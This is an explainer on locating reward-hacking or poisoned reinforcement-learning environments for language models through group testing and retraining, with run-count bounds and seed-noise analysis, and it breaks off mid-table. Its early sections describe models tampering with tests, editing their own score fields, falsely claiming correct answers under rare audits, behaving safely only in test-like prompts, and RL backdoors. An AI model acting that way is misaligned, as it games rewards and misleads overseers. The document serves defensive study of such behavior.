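# Finding Poisoned Reinforcement-Learning Environments by Group Testing and Retraining

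## The search problem and what counts as one test

In reinforcement learning, a stage in the training of large language models, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Environments contain the tasks, and developers may train one model on thousands of environments. Sometimes the finished model has an unwanted habit, such as tampering with the tests that check its code, and the developers suspect that a few of the environments taught it. They can look for those few by combining group testing with retraining. They train the model again on chosen subsets of the environments, observe which subsets bring the habit back, and work out from the pattern which environments are responsible.

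### From environment to behavior

An environment is a task setting in which the model acts, together with a verifier, the code or model that scores its attempts and so sets the reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and environment-building companies for the research institute Epoch AI, describe a typical environment as a code repository with a bug. The model can open and edit files and run commands, and the verifier runs tests to check that the bug is gone. In another environment, the model works in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the verifier compares the model's pivot table with a reference solution. One such copy may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment usually holds only one, so the number of environments can differ widely from the number of tasks.

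Training repeats a short cycle. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each recorded attempt is a rollout. The verifier scores the rollouts. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the next step is to compare each rollout with the others in its group. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G for G attempts, rollout i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

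and the update makes the text of a rollout with a positive advantage more probable and that of a rollout with a negative advantage less so. Suppose one attempt in four passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages come to about +1.7 for the pass and −0.6 for each failure. If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Developers save checkpoints along the way, copies of the model and its training state from which they can later resume.

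This cycle uses only the score. A trick that satisfies the verifier gets the same score as a genuine solution, so the update reinforces it just as much.

The scale is already large in open research. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes training Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, on 1,516 environments, each with its own verifier supplying the reward. The model's pass rate in evaluation entered a narrow band by step 40 and stayed there, while its training reward kept rising. The model kept fitting the particular environments after it had stopped learning anything that carried over, and the quirks of single environments could plausibly affect a model trained this way.

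### How an environment teaches the wrong thing

Security researchers have studied deliberate poisoning since the 2000s. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) defines poisoning as manipulating training data to damage a model's performance in use. Some attacks raise the overall error rate, while others target particular inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses both a pattern and the output it triggers. Most of this work concerned image classifiers, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that about 200 poisoned samples are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model during reinforcement learning with rule-based verifiers, with almost no effect on training performance.

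An environment can do similar damage without an attacker. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important mark of an environment's quality is resistance to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. One mentioned models that look up the answer in later versions of the repository they are supposed to repair.

GRPO can reinforce such a trick because it scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses an environment of 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model can pass by ending the program before any test runs or by hard-coding the expected outputs. Honest solutions fail these tests. If three of four attempts are honest and the fourth exits early, only the fourth gets a positive advantage (+1.7), and the next group will probably contain more early exits.

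IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a broader set of cases in four "vulnerability games", small environments that Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues built with a loophole in each. In one, the model had to submit its code inside a structured data object that also held a score field, and models learned to alter the score. In another, the model answered questions and reported whether its own answers were right. When audits were rare, it learned to claim its answers were right whether or not they were. A summarization game rewarded word sequences shared with a reference text, and the more capable models produced summaries that scored well but were less useful to readers. The last game mixed harmful and harmless requests written in different styles, and models learned to behave safely in the style that marked a test and unsafely outside it.

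The models received no instruction to cheat. In the self-grading and writing-style games, they found the exploit by chance, received a reward for it and repeated it. In the summarization game, the reward favored the exploit from the first step. IBM Research also reports that a learned exploit could carry over to new tasks and speed up the discovery of other exploits, and that a second model cheated more after being fine-tuned on a cheating model's outputs. The experiments are evidence of how a flawed environment can affect a model, but they don't measure how many ordinary environments have such flaws, because the team built the loopholes on purpose and the account gives no rates.

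A poisoned environment is one that teaches an unwanted behavior, whether someone planted the flaw or overlooked it. A culprit is an environment that contributes to the behavior under investigation. For example, an environment that teaches flattery is poisoned, but it is not a culprit in a search for the source of test tampering.

Carry-over between tasks makes it hard to find the environment responsible for a behavior by reading rollouts. Reading can work when the behavior is easy to spot in the text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a model's frequent use of goblin metaphors by comparing the rewards of outputs with and without the creature words. A subtler trait was harder to trace. After its Claude Mythos 5 model attacked real systems during a security evaluation, Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of its biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret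 evidence in favor of what it was already doing. Anthropic found instances in reinforcement-learning rollouts, but their rate did not rise over training, and it could not identify a single root cause. Retraining avoids the need to recognize the responsible environment from its rollouts, since it measures what happens to the model when that environment is absent.

### The problem and the two kinds of test

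Suppose there are N environments, of which k are culprits. The searchers don't know which ones are culprits, and usually don't know how many there are. The behavior rate is the share of evaluation prompts on which a trained model shows the unwanted behavior, and b(T) is that rate after training on a set T of environments. Inspecting the environments doesn't reveal b(T), so measuring each value requires a run, which means training the model once on one set with one random seed.

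The running example has N = 4,000 environments, of which k = 3 are poisoned. There are about 10.7 billion possible sets of three environments, and the search has to find the one set that is poisoned.

A test is a verdict on one chosen set S. It may draw on several runs, because two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different behavior rates. Tests come in two forms:

- A keep-only test trains on S alone. It is positive if the behavior appears, meaning that b(S) reaches some threshold fixed beforehand.
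- A leave-out test trains on everything except S. It is positive if the behavior disappears, meaning that the rate stays below the threshold.

Keeping only a subset S of the environments and leaving S out are formally the same operation, since leaving out S is keeping only the rest. In practice, keeping only 100 of 4,000 environments may leave a training set too small to teach the model anything, while leaving out 100 gives a model close to the original.

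Neither verdict means much without control runs. Removing 400 environments gives the model less practice, or a different mix of it, and the behavior might fade for that reason alone. So the searchers also train with no suspects removed, to confirm that the behavior comes back at all, and with a random set of the same size removed. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, made this comparison on a behavior whose cause he had planted. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving a reward bonus to rollouts that contained the answer, then retrained without the rollouts that had received the bonus. The behavior rate fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, and did not change on any seed when he removed an equal number of other rollouts instead.

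The contrast is clean, but with 20 probe prompts a fall of 15 points amounts to three prompts, and the runs predate the checks that Nautiyal later introduced to catch faulty runs. On one seed, the rate stayed at about 65% after the removal because a short round of supervised training had taught the model the association before reinforcement learning began. "Disappears" therefore has to mean a return to the rate before reinforcement learning, which is not always zero. The experiment also removed rollouts, whereas the search described here removes whole environments. Environments are more practical to remove because a developer can exclude them before a run starts, while the model produces its rollouts only during training.

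A repaired environment can also serve as a control. *Shallow Beliefs* trained models on a version of its coding environment with every loophole patched. Unlike removing an environment, replacing it with a patched copy keeps the number and kind of tasks the same, but someone must already know what to patch.

### Removing environments one at a time

The obvious way to search is to leave out each environment in turn and look for the run in which the behavior weakens. *LatentGym* (2026) used this design with four environments, training four models for about 650 steps each and leaving a different environment out of each model's training. Its purpose was to measure how well a model performs in an environment it wasn't trained on, but a search for poisoned environments could use the same design. The search needs one run per environment, so 4,000 environments require 4,000 runs, plus the control.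 Each is nearly a full training run, because it still uses 3,999 environments.

Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task. At that price, with one task per environment, a run costs about $9.6 million and the whole search about $38 billion, twice the figure they give for OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026. Smaller models cost far less to train, but the search would still cost 4,000 times as much as a single run.

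The search can also fail to identify any culprit. If any one of the three culprits is enough to teach the behavior, it survives in all 4,000 runs, because each run leaves at least two culprits in place. The searchers then learn only that removing a single environment does not stop the behavior. Single leave-outs work when each culprit adds its own share to the behavior rate, and that share is large enough to distinguish from the differences between seeds.

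Data attribution, the wider effort to trace a model's behavior to its training data, also faced the problem that retraining takes a lot of compute. According to *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), the field moved from exact leave-one-out retraining to approximations as models and datasets grew, but left a gap in reinforcement learning. The approximations are not yet a safe substitute for retraining there. Nautiyal tested several that use gradients (the directions in which each piece of training pushes the model's parameters). On two of three seeds, ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behavior, matched or beat the best of them.

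### Pooling the suspects

Group testing began in 1943, when the economist Robert Dorfman proposed a way to screen army recruits for syphilis with fewer tests. The laboratory mixes blood samples from several men and tests the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group with one test. If the result is positive, the laboratory tests each man separately. If one man in a hundred is infected and each group has eleven men, this takes about 20 tests per hundred men on average instead of 100. The saving depends on infections being rare, as culprits are in the running example.

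The parts carry over to environments as follows. The last row assumes that a single culprit is enough to teach the behavior.

| | Blood test | Keep-only test | Leave-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | one man's sample | one environment | one environment |
| Pool | the samples in the mixture | the environments in the training set | the environments removed from it |
| Positive result | the mixture reacts | the behavior appears | the behavior disappears |
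| Meaning of a positive | at least one man in the pool is infected | at least one culprit is in the pool | every culprit is in the pool |

Under that assumption, the keep-only test follows Dorfman's rule exactly. Dividing the 4,000 environments into 40 pools of 100 and training once on each pool takes 40 runs. Three poisoned environments can make at most three pools test positive, so these runs clear at least 3,700 environments. Better designs need fewer runs.

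Group testing is harder with training runs than with blood tests. Harmless environments in a pool may well change what a model learns from a poisoned one, whereas healthy blood in a mixture does not change whether a sample is infected. The same pool can also give different results on different seeds, and the compute a run needs depends on how much training it includes.

### What researchers have tried so far

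Most parts of this method have some evidence behind them. Pooling has eight decades of theory and use. In one small model with one planted behavior, Nautiyal showed that retraining without the responsible material can reduce a behavior learned in reinforcement learning when removing random material does not. *LatentGym* includes retraining with whole environments left out, though only four of them, and *LegoEnv* shows that training on well over a thousand environments is feasible outside the largest companies. No research preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine these parts into a group-testing search over thousands of language-model environments. A forum post or company blog may describe such a search, and a developer could have run one without publishing it.

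## Theory of the number of runs when results are reliable

The number of runs a search needs is easiest to work out under two assumptions. The first is that any one culprit is enough to teach the behavior, whichever other environments are in the training set. The second is that every test gives the right verdict, so each test needs only one run. These assumptions ignore seed noise and culprits that teach the behavior only in combination, but they reduce the search to the standard group testing problem, for which mathematicians have nearly exact answers.

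### The counting bound

A search with T tests ends with a list of T yes-or-no verdicts, and there are 2^T possible lists. If two sets of culprits produce the same list, the searchers cannot tell them apart. To be sure of naming the right set, they need at least as many lists as there are possible sets:

2^T ≥ C(N, k), or T ≥ log₂ C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k environments out of N. In the running example, C(4,000, 3) is 10,658,668,000, and its logarithm is about 33.3. Thirty-three tests give 8.6 billion lists, which is too few, and 34 give 17.2 billion. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing*, call this the counting bound. It holds whether the searchers choose each test after seeing earlier results or fix all of them beforehand.

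Accepting some risk of a wrong answer hardly lowers the number. Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013), in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing*, proved that if all sets of k are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one is at most

2^T / C(N, k).

T tests can produce at most 2^T different lists of verdicts, and the searchers can give only one answer for each list, so they can correctly identify at most 2^T of the possible sets of culprits. This limits the chance of naming all three culprits to 81% with 33 tests, 10% with 30, and about 1 in 10,000 with 20. An older bound, T / log₂ C(N, k), allowed a 60% chance with 20 tests. The new bound applies only to naming all three, so a search that stops early may still have found one or two.

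Searchers who have read some rollouts may suspect certain environments more than others. Johnson (2015), in *Strong converses for group testing in the finite blocklength regime*, covers this case by replacing log₂ C(N, k) with the entropy, a measure of the searchers' uncertainty in bits. If each environment is a culprit with its own probability p, independently of the rest, the entropy is the sum over all environments of

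h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose each environment has a 3 in 4,000 chance of being a culprit. The entropy is then 35.5 bits, slightly above 33.3 because the number of culprits is now uncertain too. Now suppose that 100 environments look suspicious and have a 2% chance each, while the other 3,900 contain one culprit on average. The entropy falls to 27.5 bits. Reading rollouts first could save about eight runs if the suspicions are well founded.

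The bound also depends on reducing each run to a yes or a no. If the behavior rate rose measurably with each additional culprit, a run in the running example could have four outcomes (none, one, two or three culprits present) and yield up to two bits. Experiments are needed to find out whether behavior rates rise this consistently.

### Halving with one culprit

With a single culprit, a search can meet the counting bound exactly when N is a power of two. Suppose there are 16 environments, numbered 0 to 15, and number 11 is the culprit. A control run has confirmed that training on all 16 produces the behavior.

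1. They keep environments 0 to 7. The behavior does not appear, so the culprit is among 8 to 15.
2. They keep 8 to 11. The behavior appears, so the culprit is one of these four.
3. They keep 8 and 9. The behavior does not appear, which leaves 10 and 11.
4. They keep 10. The behavior does not appear, so the culprit is 11.

Four runs are enough because log₂ 16 = 4. For 4,000 environments the number is 12, since 2¹² is 4,096.

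A model trained on environment 10 alone would probably learn too little to show any behavior. The searchers can avoid this by adding environments they have already cleared, because harmless environments do not change the result under the assumptions made here. By the last step they have cleared 14 of the 16, so they can train on everything except environment 11, which turns the keep-only test into a leave-out test. The behavior disappears in this run. Adding cleared environments does make the training set larger in each run.

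### How many environments to keep

Halving is efficient with one culprit because the two results of each test are equally likely. But with three culprits, leaving out a random half of the 4,000 environments removes the behavior only if all three are in that half, which happens 1 time in 8. Such a test gives h(1/8), or about 0.54 bits, of information on average, compared with 1 bit if both results were equally likely.

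Leaving out fewer environments is worse. If the searchers leave out 400 at random, the behavior disappears only about once in 1,000 attempts. Because the result is so predictable, the test yields about 0.01 bits of information, yet it requires nearly a full training run.

The best share follows from one equation. If the searchers keep a random share s of the environments, the behavior fails to appear when all k culprits are outside that share, which has probability (1 − s)^k. Setting this to one half gives

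s = 1 − 2^(−1/k).

For k = 3, the formula gives 20.6%, or 825 environments, and the test yields about 1 bit of information. The same run can also be described as a leave-out test that removes the other 3,175. For large k, the formula is close to 0.69/k, so the best pool contains about 0.69 culprits on average, however many there are in total.

| Culprits among 4,000 | Best share to keep | Environments kept | Information from the best pool | Information from leaving out half |
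|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2,000 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 29% | 1,172 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits |
| 3 | 21% | 825 | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| 5 | 13% | 518 | 1 bit | 0.20 bits |
| 10 | 6.7% | 268 | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |

A pool of 825 environments is probably large enough to train on, since the LegoEnv team trained a model on 1,516. With ten poisoned environments, the best pool has only 268, and at the start of a search there are no cleared environments to enlarge it.

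### Splitting with several culprits

Halving still works with several culprits if the searchers look for one at a time. They retrain on the first half of the environments, then continue within that half if the behavior appears and within the other half if it doesn't. After finding a culprit, they remove it and start again on the rest. As Baldassini and colleagues note, this takes at most k⌈log₂ N⌉ runs, which is 36 in the running example. The method is inefficient at the start of each pass. The first pool, with 2,000 environments, has a 7 in 8 chance of containing a culprit, so testing it gives little information.

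Hwang's generalized binary splitting starts with a smaller pool, whose size is a power of two chosen so that the behavior appears about half the time. If the behavior does not appear, that one run clears the whole pool. If it does, repeatedly halving the pool finds a poisoned environment, and the searchers choose a new pool size for the remaining environments.

Suppose the environments are now numbered from 1, the three culprits are environments 700, 2,100 and 3,600, and the searchers know there are three. They always keep the lower-numbered half first, so when they find environment 700 they have also cleared every lower-numbered environment.

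| First pool | Chance that the behavior appears | What happens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 59% | It appears, and ten halvings find 700 | 11 |
| 701–1,724 | 52% | It does not appear, which clears the pool | 1 |
| 1,725–2,236 | 40% | It appears, and nine halvings find 2,100 | 10 |
| 2,101–4,000 | certain | Eleven halvings find 3,600 | 11 |

This search takes 33 runs, one fewer than the counting bound. This is possible because the bound applies to the worst case, and some sets of culprits are easier to find than others. Baldassini and colleagues give Hwang's worst-case guarantee as log₂ C(N, k) + k runs, which is 36 here, no better than repeated halving.

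The advantage of generalized splitting over repeated halving appears when there are more culprits. With 30 culprits among 4,000 environments, repeated halving may need 360 runs, while generalized splitting needs at most 281. The counting bound is 252. Aldridge and colleagues derive the same leading term from a simpler version that divides the environments into k equal blocks and applies repeated halving to each. They also report that later variants need somewhat fewer runs.

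Formulas meant for very large N can be inaccurate at the size of the running example. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) gives the number of runs Hwang's method needs as about k log₂(N/k), which would be 31 in the running example. No method can guarantee finding the culprits in so few runs. The formula omits terms proportional to k, which are a noticeable part of the total when there are only three culprits.

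### Choosing every pool in advance

An adaptive search of 36 runs also takes up to 36 rounds, because the searchers must wait for each result before choosing the next pool. A developer who can train many models at once may prefer a non-adaptive design, in which all runs start together.

With a single culprit, this requires no extra runs. If 16 environments are numbered from 0 to 15 in binary, each of four runs can keep the environments that have a 1 in one particular digit. If environment 11 (1011) is the culprit, the behavior appears in the runs for the first, third and fourth digits but not the second, which identifies it. The method fails with two culprits. If environment 4 (0100) is also a culprit, the behavior appears in all four runs, and the result wrongly identifies environment 15 (1111), which is harmless. Four more runs on the complementary pools would reveal that there is more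 than one culprit, because a single culprit produces the behavior in exactly one run of each pair.

Designs for finding several poisoned environments usually fill the pools at random, and the searchers then need a rule for identifying the poisoned environments from the test results. A small example shows how the main rules differ. There are six environments, A to F, and B and E are poisoned.

| Environments kept | Behavior |
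|---|---|
| A, C, F | does not appear |
| A, B | appears |
| B, D, E | appears |
| C, E | appears |

COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit) clears every environment that was in a run without the behavior and flags the rest as poisoned. Here it clears A, C and F and flags B, D and E, although D is harmless. DD (definite defectives) starts with the same candidates but flags only those that are the sole candidate in some pool. B is the only candidate in the second pool and E is the only one in the fourth, so both must be poisoned. DD assumes that D is harmless, which is correct.

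Under the present assumptions, COMP never misses a culprit, and DD never accuses a harmless environment.

The number of runs COMP needs follows from the chance that a harmless environment escapes. Let each pool include each environment with probability p. A given run clears a given harmless environment if it includes that environment and none of the k culprits, which has probability p(1 − p)^k. This is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). For three culprits p is 1/4, each pool has about 1,000 environments, and the probability is 0.105. The chance that any of the N − k harmless environments escapes all T runs is therefore at most

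(N − k) · (1 − p(1 − p)^k)^T.

In the running example this falls below 1% at 116 runs.

DD can tolerate a few uncleared harmless environments, as long as each culprit appears at least once in a pool where every other environment has been cleared. With the same random pools, its chance of success passes 99% at about 80 runs. *Group testing algorithms* (2013) also found that DD far outperforms COMP in simulations with 500 items and 10 culprits.

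A more thorough rule looks for the smallest set of environments that is consistent with all the results. The hardest rival sets to rule out, of which there are about 12,000, contain two of the three poisoned environments and one harmless one. A random pool distinguishes such a rival from the true set when it contains neither of the two shared environments and exactly one of the two that differ. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p)³, or 0.21. After about 60 runs, the chance that any rival remains is less than 1%.

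Aldridge and colleagues treat this rule mainly as a benchmark, because the computation can become infeasible when there are many culprits. The computation is easy with three culprits. After 60 runs, COMP's clearing step leaves about eight candidates on average, so a computer only has to compare a few dozen sets of three.

The developer may not need to identify the culprits exactly. After 40 runs, COMP leaves about 49 candidates on average, including all three culprits. The developer could have people inspect these candidates, or could remove them all (about 1.2% of the environments) and retrain. DD is less suitable for stopping early because its mistakes leave culprits in the training set. If any one culprit is enough to cause the behavior, a single missed culprit will preserve the behavior after retraining.

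Both rules improve if each environment is assigned to about the same number of pools, instead of deciding independently whether to include it in each pool. The gain that Aldridge and colleagues report corresponds to just under a quarter fewer runs when N is large. They also show that, as N grows, the best one-round designs come as close to the counting bound as adaptive ones if the number of culprits grows no faster than about N^0.409. Three culprits among 4,000 environments are well within that range, but the difference between 60 runs and 36 shows that 4,000 is too small for the gap to have closed.

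These one-round figures allow a 1% chance of failure. A fixed design that works for every possible set of three culprits needs many more runs. The usual argument that such designs exist requires, for every set of three and every harmless environment outside it, a run that includes the harmless environment but none of the three. With p = 1/4, it shows that 282 runs are enough.

### Trading runs for rounds

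Adding a second round removes most of the extra runs needed to identify the poisoned environments with certainty. Dorfman's method tests non-overlapping pools in the first round, then tests each member of the positive pools individually in the second. With the best pool size, it takes at most about 2√(Nk) runs, or roughly 220 in the running example.

Overlapping random pools do much better. In the first round, the searchers train on 55 pools in parallel, with one run per pool, and clear what they can with COMP's rule. This leaves about nine harmless environments and the three poisoned ones. In the second round, they test each of these twelve separately, adding cleared environments to make the training set large enough. This takes about 67 runs on average and identifies the poisoned environments with certainty.

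| Design for 3 culprits in 4,000 | Runs | Rounds | Names all three correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving or generalized splitting | at most 36 | up to 36 | always |
| Random pools, smallest consistent set | about 60 | 1 | 99% |
| Random pools, DD | about 80 | 1 | 99% |
| Random pools, COMP | 116 | 1 | 99% |
| Fixed design that works for every set | 282 | 1 | always |
| Dorfman's method | about 220 | 2 | always |
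| Random pools, then single tests | about 67 on average | 2 | always |

Going from 36 rounds to two roughly doubles the number of runs. This is probably worthwhile for a developer with enough hardware to train dozens of models in parallel, though it depends on how long a round takes and what each run costs. Using more than two rounds reduces the number of runs again. Aldridge and colleagues report that when N is very large, four rounds are enough to approach the counting bound and still identify the answer with certainty, which suggests that making the search fully adaptive gains little.

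### When the number of culprits is unknown or large

The searchers usually don't know k, but repeated halving still works. After finding each culprit, they remove it and train once on the remaining environments. If the behavior appears, there is another culprit to find, and if it doesn't, the search is over. In the running example, these checks and the control run at the start raise the maximum from 36 runs to 40. The final check also shows directly that removing the environments they found stops the behavior.

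A one-round design is more sensitive to a wrong estimate of k, because the best pool size depends on k. Suppose the searchers plan 116 runs for three culprits and there are really six. Fewer pools are free of culprits, so COMP flags about 20 harmless environments along with the six. The searchers can reduce this risk by planning for an upper limit on k. A design for up to ten culprits needs 362 runs for a 99% chance of success, which is about three times as many as necessary if there are only three.

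The searchers can instead estimate k first. One way is to keep a random half of the environments, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and see where the behavior stops appearing. With three culprits, it appears in a random quarter 58% of the time, in an eighth 33% and in a sixteenth 18%. One series gives only a rough estimate, but repeating it narrows the range. According to Aldridge and colleagues, the number of tests needed for a good estimate grows only with log N if the searchers fix the tests in advance, and only with log log k if they use earlier results to choose each test.

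A large number of culprits makes every method more expensive.

| Culprits among 4,000 | Counting bound | Generalized splitting, at most | Repeated halving, at most | COMP in one round, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 45 |
| 3 | 34 | 36 | 36 | 116 |
| 10 | 98 | 107 | 120 | 362 |
| 30 | 252 | 281 | 360 | 1,063 |
| 300 | 1,532 | 1,831 | 3,600 | more than 4,000 |

At 300 culprits, COMP needs more runs than testing every environment separately. *Information-theoretic and algorithmic thresholds for group testing* (2019) states that, among all one-round designs, separate tests are optimal as N grows if the culprits are a fixed share of all items.

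Adaptive searches keep their advantage over separate tests up to a higher proportion of culprits. *Rates of adaptive group testing in the linear regime* (2019) describes a form of binary splitting that can still yield more than 0.9 bits per test in this situation. But Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof by Riccio and Colbourn that no method that guarantees a correct answer can outperform separate tests once culprits make up 36.9% of the items, or 1,476 of the 4,000 environments.

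Pooling would probably become impractical well before that point. With 30 culprits, the most informative first pool has 91 environments, and with 300 it has nine. A model trained on nine environments may not learn enough to show the behavior even when a culprit is among them.

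## Theory of seed noise

The run counts so far assume that every verdict is correct. But the behavior rate varies with the random seed, so a run can get the wrong verdict when its rate is near the threshold. The calculations below allow for such errors but still assume that any one culprit is enough to teach the behavior.

### From a behavior rate to a verdict

Suppose the searchers train on one subset with r seeds, give each of the r models m evaluation prompts, and average the r rates. The variance of that average is

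σ²/r + p(1 − p)/(rm),

where p is the average behavior rate over all possible seeds and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The second term comes from the evaluation. A model that shows the behavior on 12% of all possible prompts may show it on 10% or 14% of a particular sample, and more prompts shrink that error. They do nothing to the first term, because the extra prompts go to the same r models. If a lucky seed produced a model with a rate of 18%, a longer evaluation only measures the 18% more precisely.

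With p = 12%, σ = 4 percentage points and a single seed, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 5.2 points with 100 prompts, 4.1 with 1,000 and 4.0 with 10,000. Beyond about 1,000 prompts, only more runs reduce it noticeably.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) attributes the difference to correlation between questions. Sampling noise in a model's answers is independent across questions, so it averages out over a long evaluation. The averaging formula fails when a training seed shifts the answers to many questions together, as it can. Measured seed noise ranges from about as large as evaluation noise (*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, 2026) to roughly fifty times as large (*Projected Distillation*, 2026).

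A run is judged to contain a culprit if its behavior rate is above a threshold. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is 8%, runs without a culprit average a rate of 4%, and runs with one average 12%. The seed standard deviation is 4 percentage points in both cases, and evaluation noise is small enough to ignore. Each average is then one standard deviation from the threshold. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the error chance q is about 0.16, both for a run without a culprit ending above 8% and for a run with one ending below it.

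The normal curve is a rough fit here, since it puts 16% of the culprit-free runs below a rate of zero. Real rates would probably cluster near zero, with a few seeds far above. If there are enough control runs, counting how often they cross the threshold is safer.

A few control runs give only a rough estimate of σ, the standard deviation between seeds. If five runs give an estimate of 4 points, the 95% interval for the true value is 2.4 to 11.5 points, assuming a normal distribution. With twenty runs, the same estimate has an interval of 3.0 to 5.8. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages each run's scores over its last few checkpoints before computing the standard deviation between seeds. This smooths out fluctuations between checkpoints without any extra training, but it doesn't remove differences between runs that persist to the end of training.

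### The noisy lower bound

A correct verdict can supply one bit of information. A verdict that is wrong with chance q supplies at most 1 − h(q) bits, where h is the entropy function from the previous section. The missing h(q) bits are the searchers' uncertainty about whether the verdict was wrong. Dividing the counting bound by what remains gives

T ≥ log₂ C(N, k) / (1 − h(q)).

Chan, Che and colleagues (2011), in *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements*, prove a version of this bound with a slightly smaller numerator, k log₂(N/k). They call the bound folklore and found no earlier proof that covered their case.

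In the invented example, 1 − h(q) is 0.369. The running example needs 33.3 bits, so it takes about 91 runs at this noise level, compared with 34 tests without noise.

The bound is very sensitive to σ, the seed standard deviation. It would be 40 runs if σ were 2 points instead of 4, and 307 runs if σ were 8 points. Searchers who have estimated σ from only five control runs can't tell whether the bound is 46 runs or more than 600.

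Ninety-one is also only a minimum, and some decoding rules from the noise-free case no longer work. COMP, for example, clears an environment after a single run in which the behavior doesn't appear. In its 116-run design, each of the three culprits is in about 29 pools. With an error chance of 0.16 per run, the probability that at least one of those runs misses the behavior, and that COMP therefore clears the culprit, is above 99%.

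Chan and colleagues analyze a tolerant version that flags an environment if the behavior appears in a large enough share of the runs that include it. When each pool is a random quarter of the environments, the behavior appears in 84% of the runs that include a given culprit and 55% of those that include a given harmless environment. A cutoff of about 74% separates the two, but a standard tail bound guarantees a 99% chance of success only with about 750 runs.

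Comparing whole sets takes far fewer runs. No set of three is likely to agree with every verdict, so the searchers choose the set that contradicts the fewest. The calculation that gave about 60 runs for the smallest consistent set now gives about 240. A computer can compare all 10.7 billion sets of three culprits, but not all sets of thirty. *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2024) found that the guarantees its authors knew of for practical one-round algorithms fell short of what the test results would in principle allow. It did not provide an efficient algorithm that closes this gap, leaving that to other work.

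Noise also makes the fallback of testing every environment separately impractical. Without noise, that takes 4,000 runs. With q = 0.16, each environment needs about 21 seeds to keep the chance of any mistake among the 4,000 below 1%, for a total of 84,000 runs. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (Hintze, Krieg and colleagues, 2024) proves that when culprits are a fixed share of the N environments and the error chances are constant, the number of tests must grow like N ln N, even for an adaptive search.

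### Another seed or another subset

Training on each subset several times and averaging the results reduces seed noise. Averaging three seeds lowers the standard deviation from 4 points to 2.3 and the chance of error from 0.16 to 0.04. The search then needs fewer subsets, but each one requires three training runs.

| Seeds per subset | Error chance | Bits per subset, at most | Subsets, at least | Runs, at least |
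|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 91 | 91 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 55.3 | 111 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 44.4 | 133 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 36.9 | 185 |

Training on the same subset with three seeds takes three times as much compute as with one but provides only about twice as much information, because the later seeds mostly confirm the first result. A run on a new subset tests a different division of the environments, so it is usually more useful than another seed on the same subset.

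These are lower bounds, so comparing them does not prove that a real search behaves the same way. The one-round design that compares whole sets does follow the pattern, needing about 240 runs with one seed per subset and about 310 with three. Repetition still makes sense when few subsets are left to distinguish, as at the end of a search. It also helps when the decoding rule cannot tolerate wrong verdicts, as with COMP.

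Thresholding also discards information. Rates of 8.1% and 16% both count as "the behavior appears," but 16% is much stronger evidence of a culprit. Under the invented numbers, a rate of x percent is e^((x − 8)/2) times as likely with a culprit in the pool as without one. This factor is 1.05 at 8.1%, 7 at 12% and 55 at 16%, whereas a positive verdict alone always gives a factor of 5.3. Using the rates themselves lowers the minimum from 91 runs to 69, and the one-round design from 240 runs to about 160. Testing new subsets is still better than repeating seeds, since three seeds per subset would raise the 69 to 118 and the 160 to 235.

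The gain from using the full values depends on knowing the shape of the distribution. A few seeds with unusually high rates would distort a calculation that assumes a normal curve, whereas a threshold limits any one run's influence. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025), which applies noisy search to data privacy, uses a threshold despite the loss and leaves a search that uses the full values to future work.

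### Noisy binary search

Ordinary halving discards half of the environments after each run, so a single wrong verdict can remove the culprit for good. Noisy binary search keeps every environment and gives each a probability of being the culprit. In the simplest case there is one culprit, and the searchers repeat three steps:

1. They choose a pool whose environments have a combined probability of one half.
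2. They train on that pool and note whether the behavior appears.
3. They update the probabilities by Bayes' rule. With an error chance of 0.16, they multiply the probabilities on the side the verdict favors by 2 × 0.84 = 1.68, and those on the other side by 2 × 0.16 = 0.32.

One verdict raises the probability that the favored half contains the poisoned environment from 50% to 84%. A second run on the same pool raises it to 96.5% if the verdict is the same and returns it to 50% if the verdict is the opposite. The search normally moves to a new pool instead, for the reason given above.

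The earlier example of 16 environments, with environment 11 as the culprit, shows how the search recovers from an error. Each environment starts with a 6.25% probability of being the culprit.

| Environments kept | Verdict | Probability of environment 11 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | does not appear (correct) | 10.5% |
| 0–3 and 8–11 | does not appear (wrong) | 3.4% |
| 0, 1 and 8–13 | appears (correct) | 5.6% |

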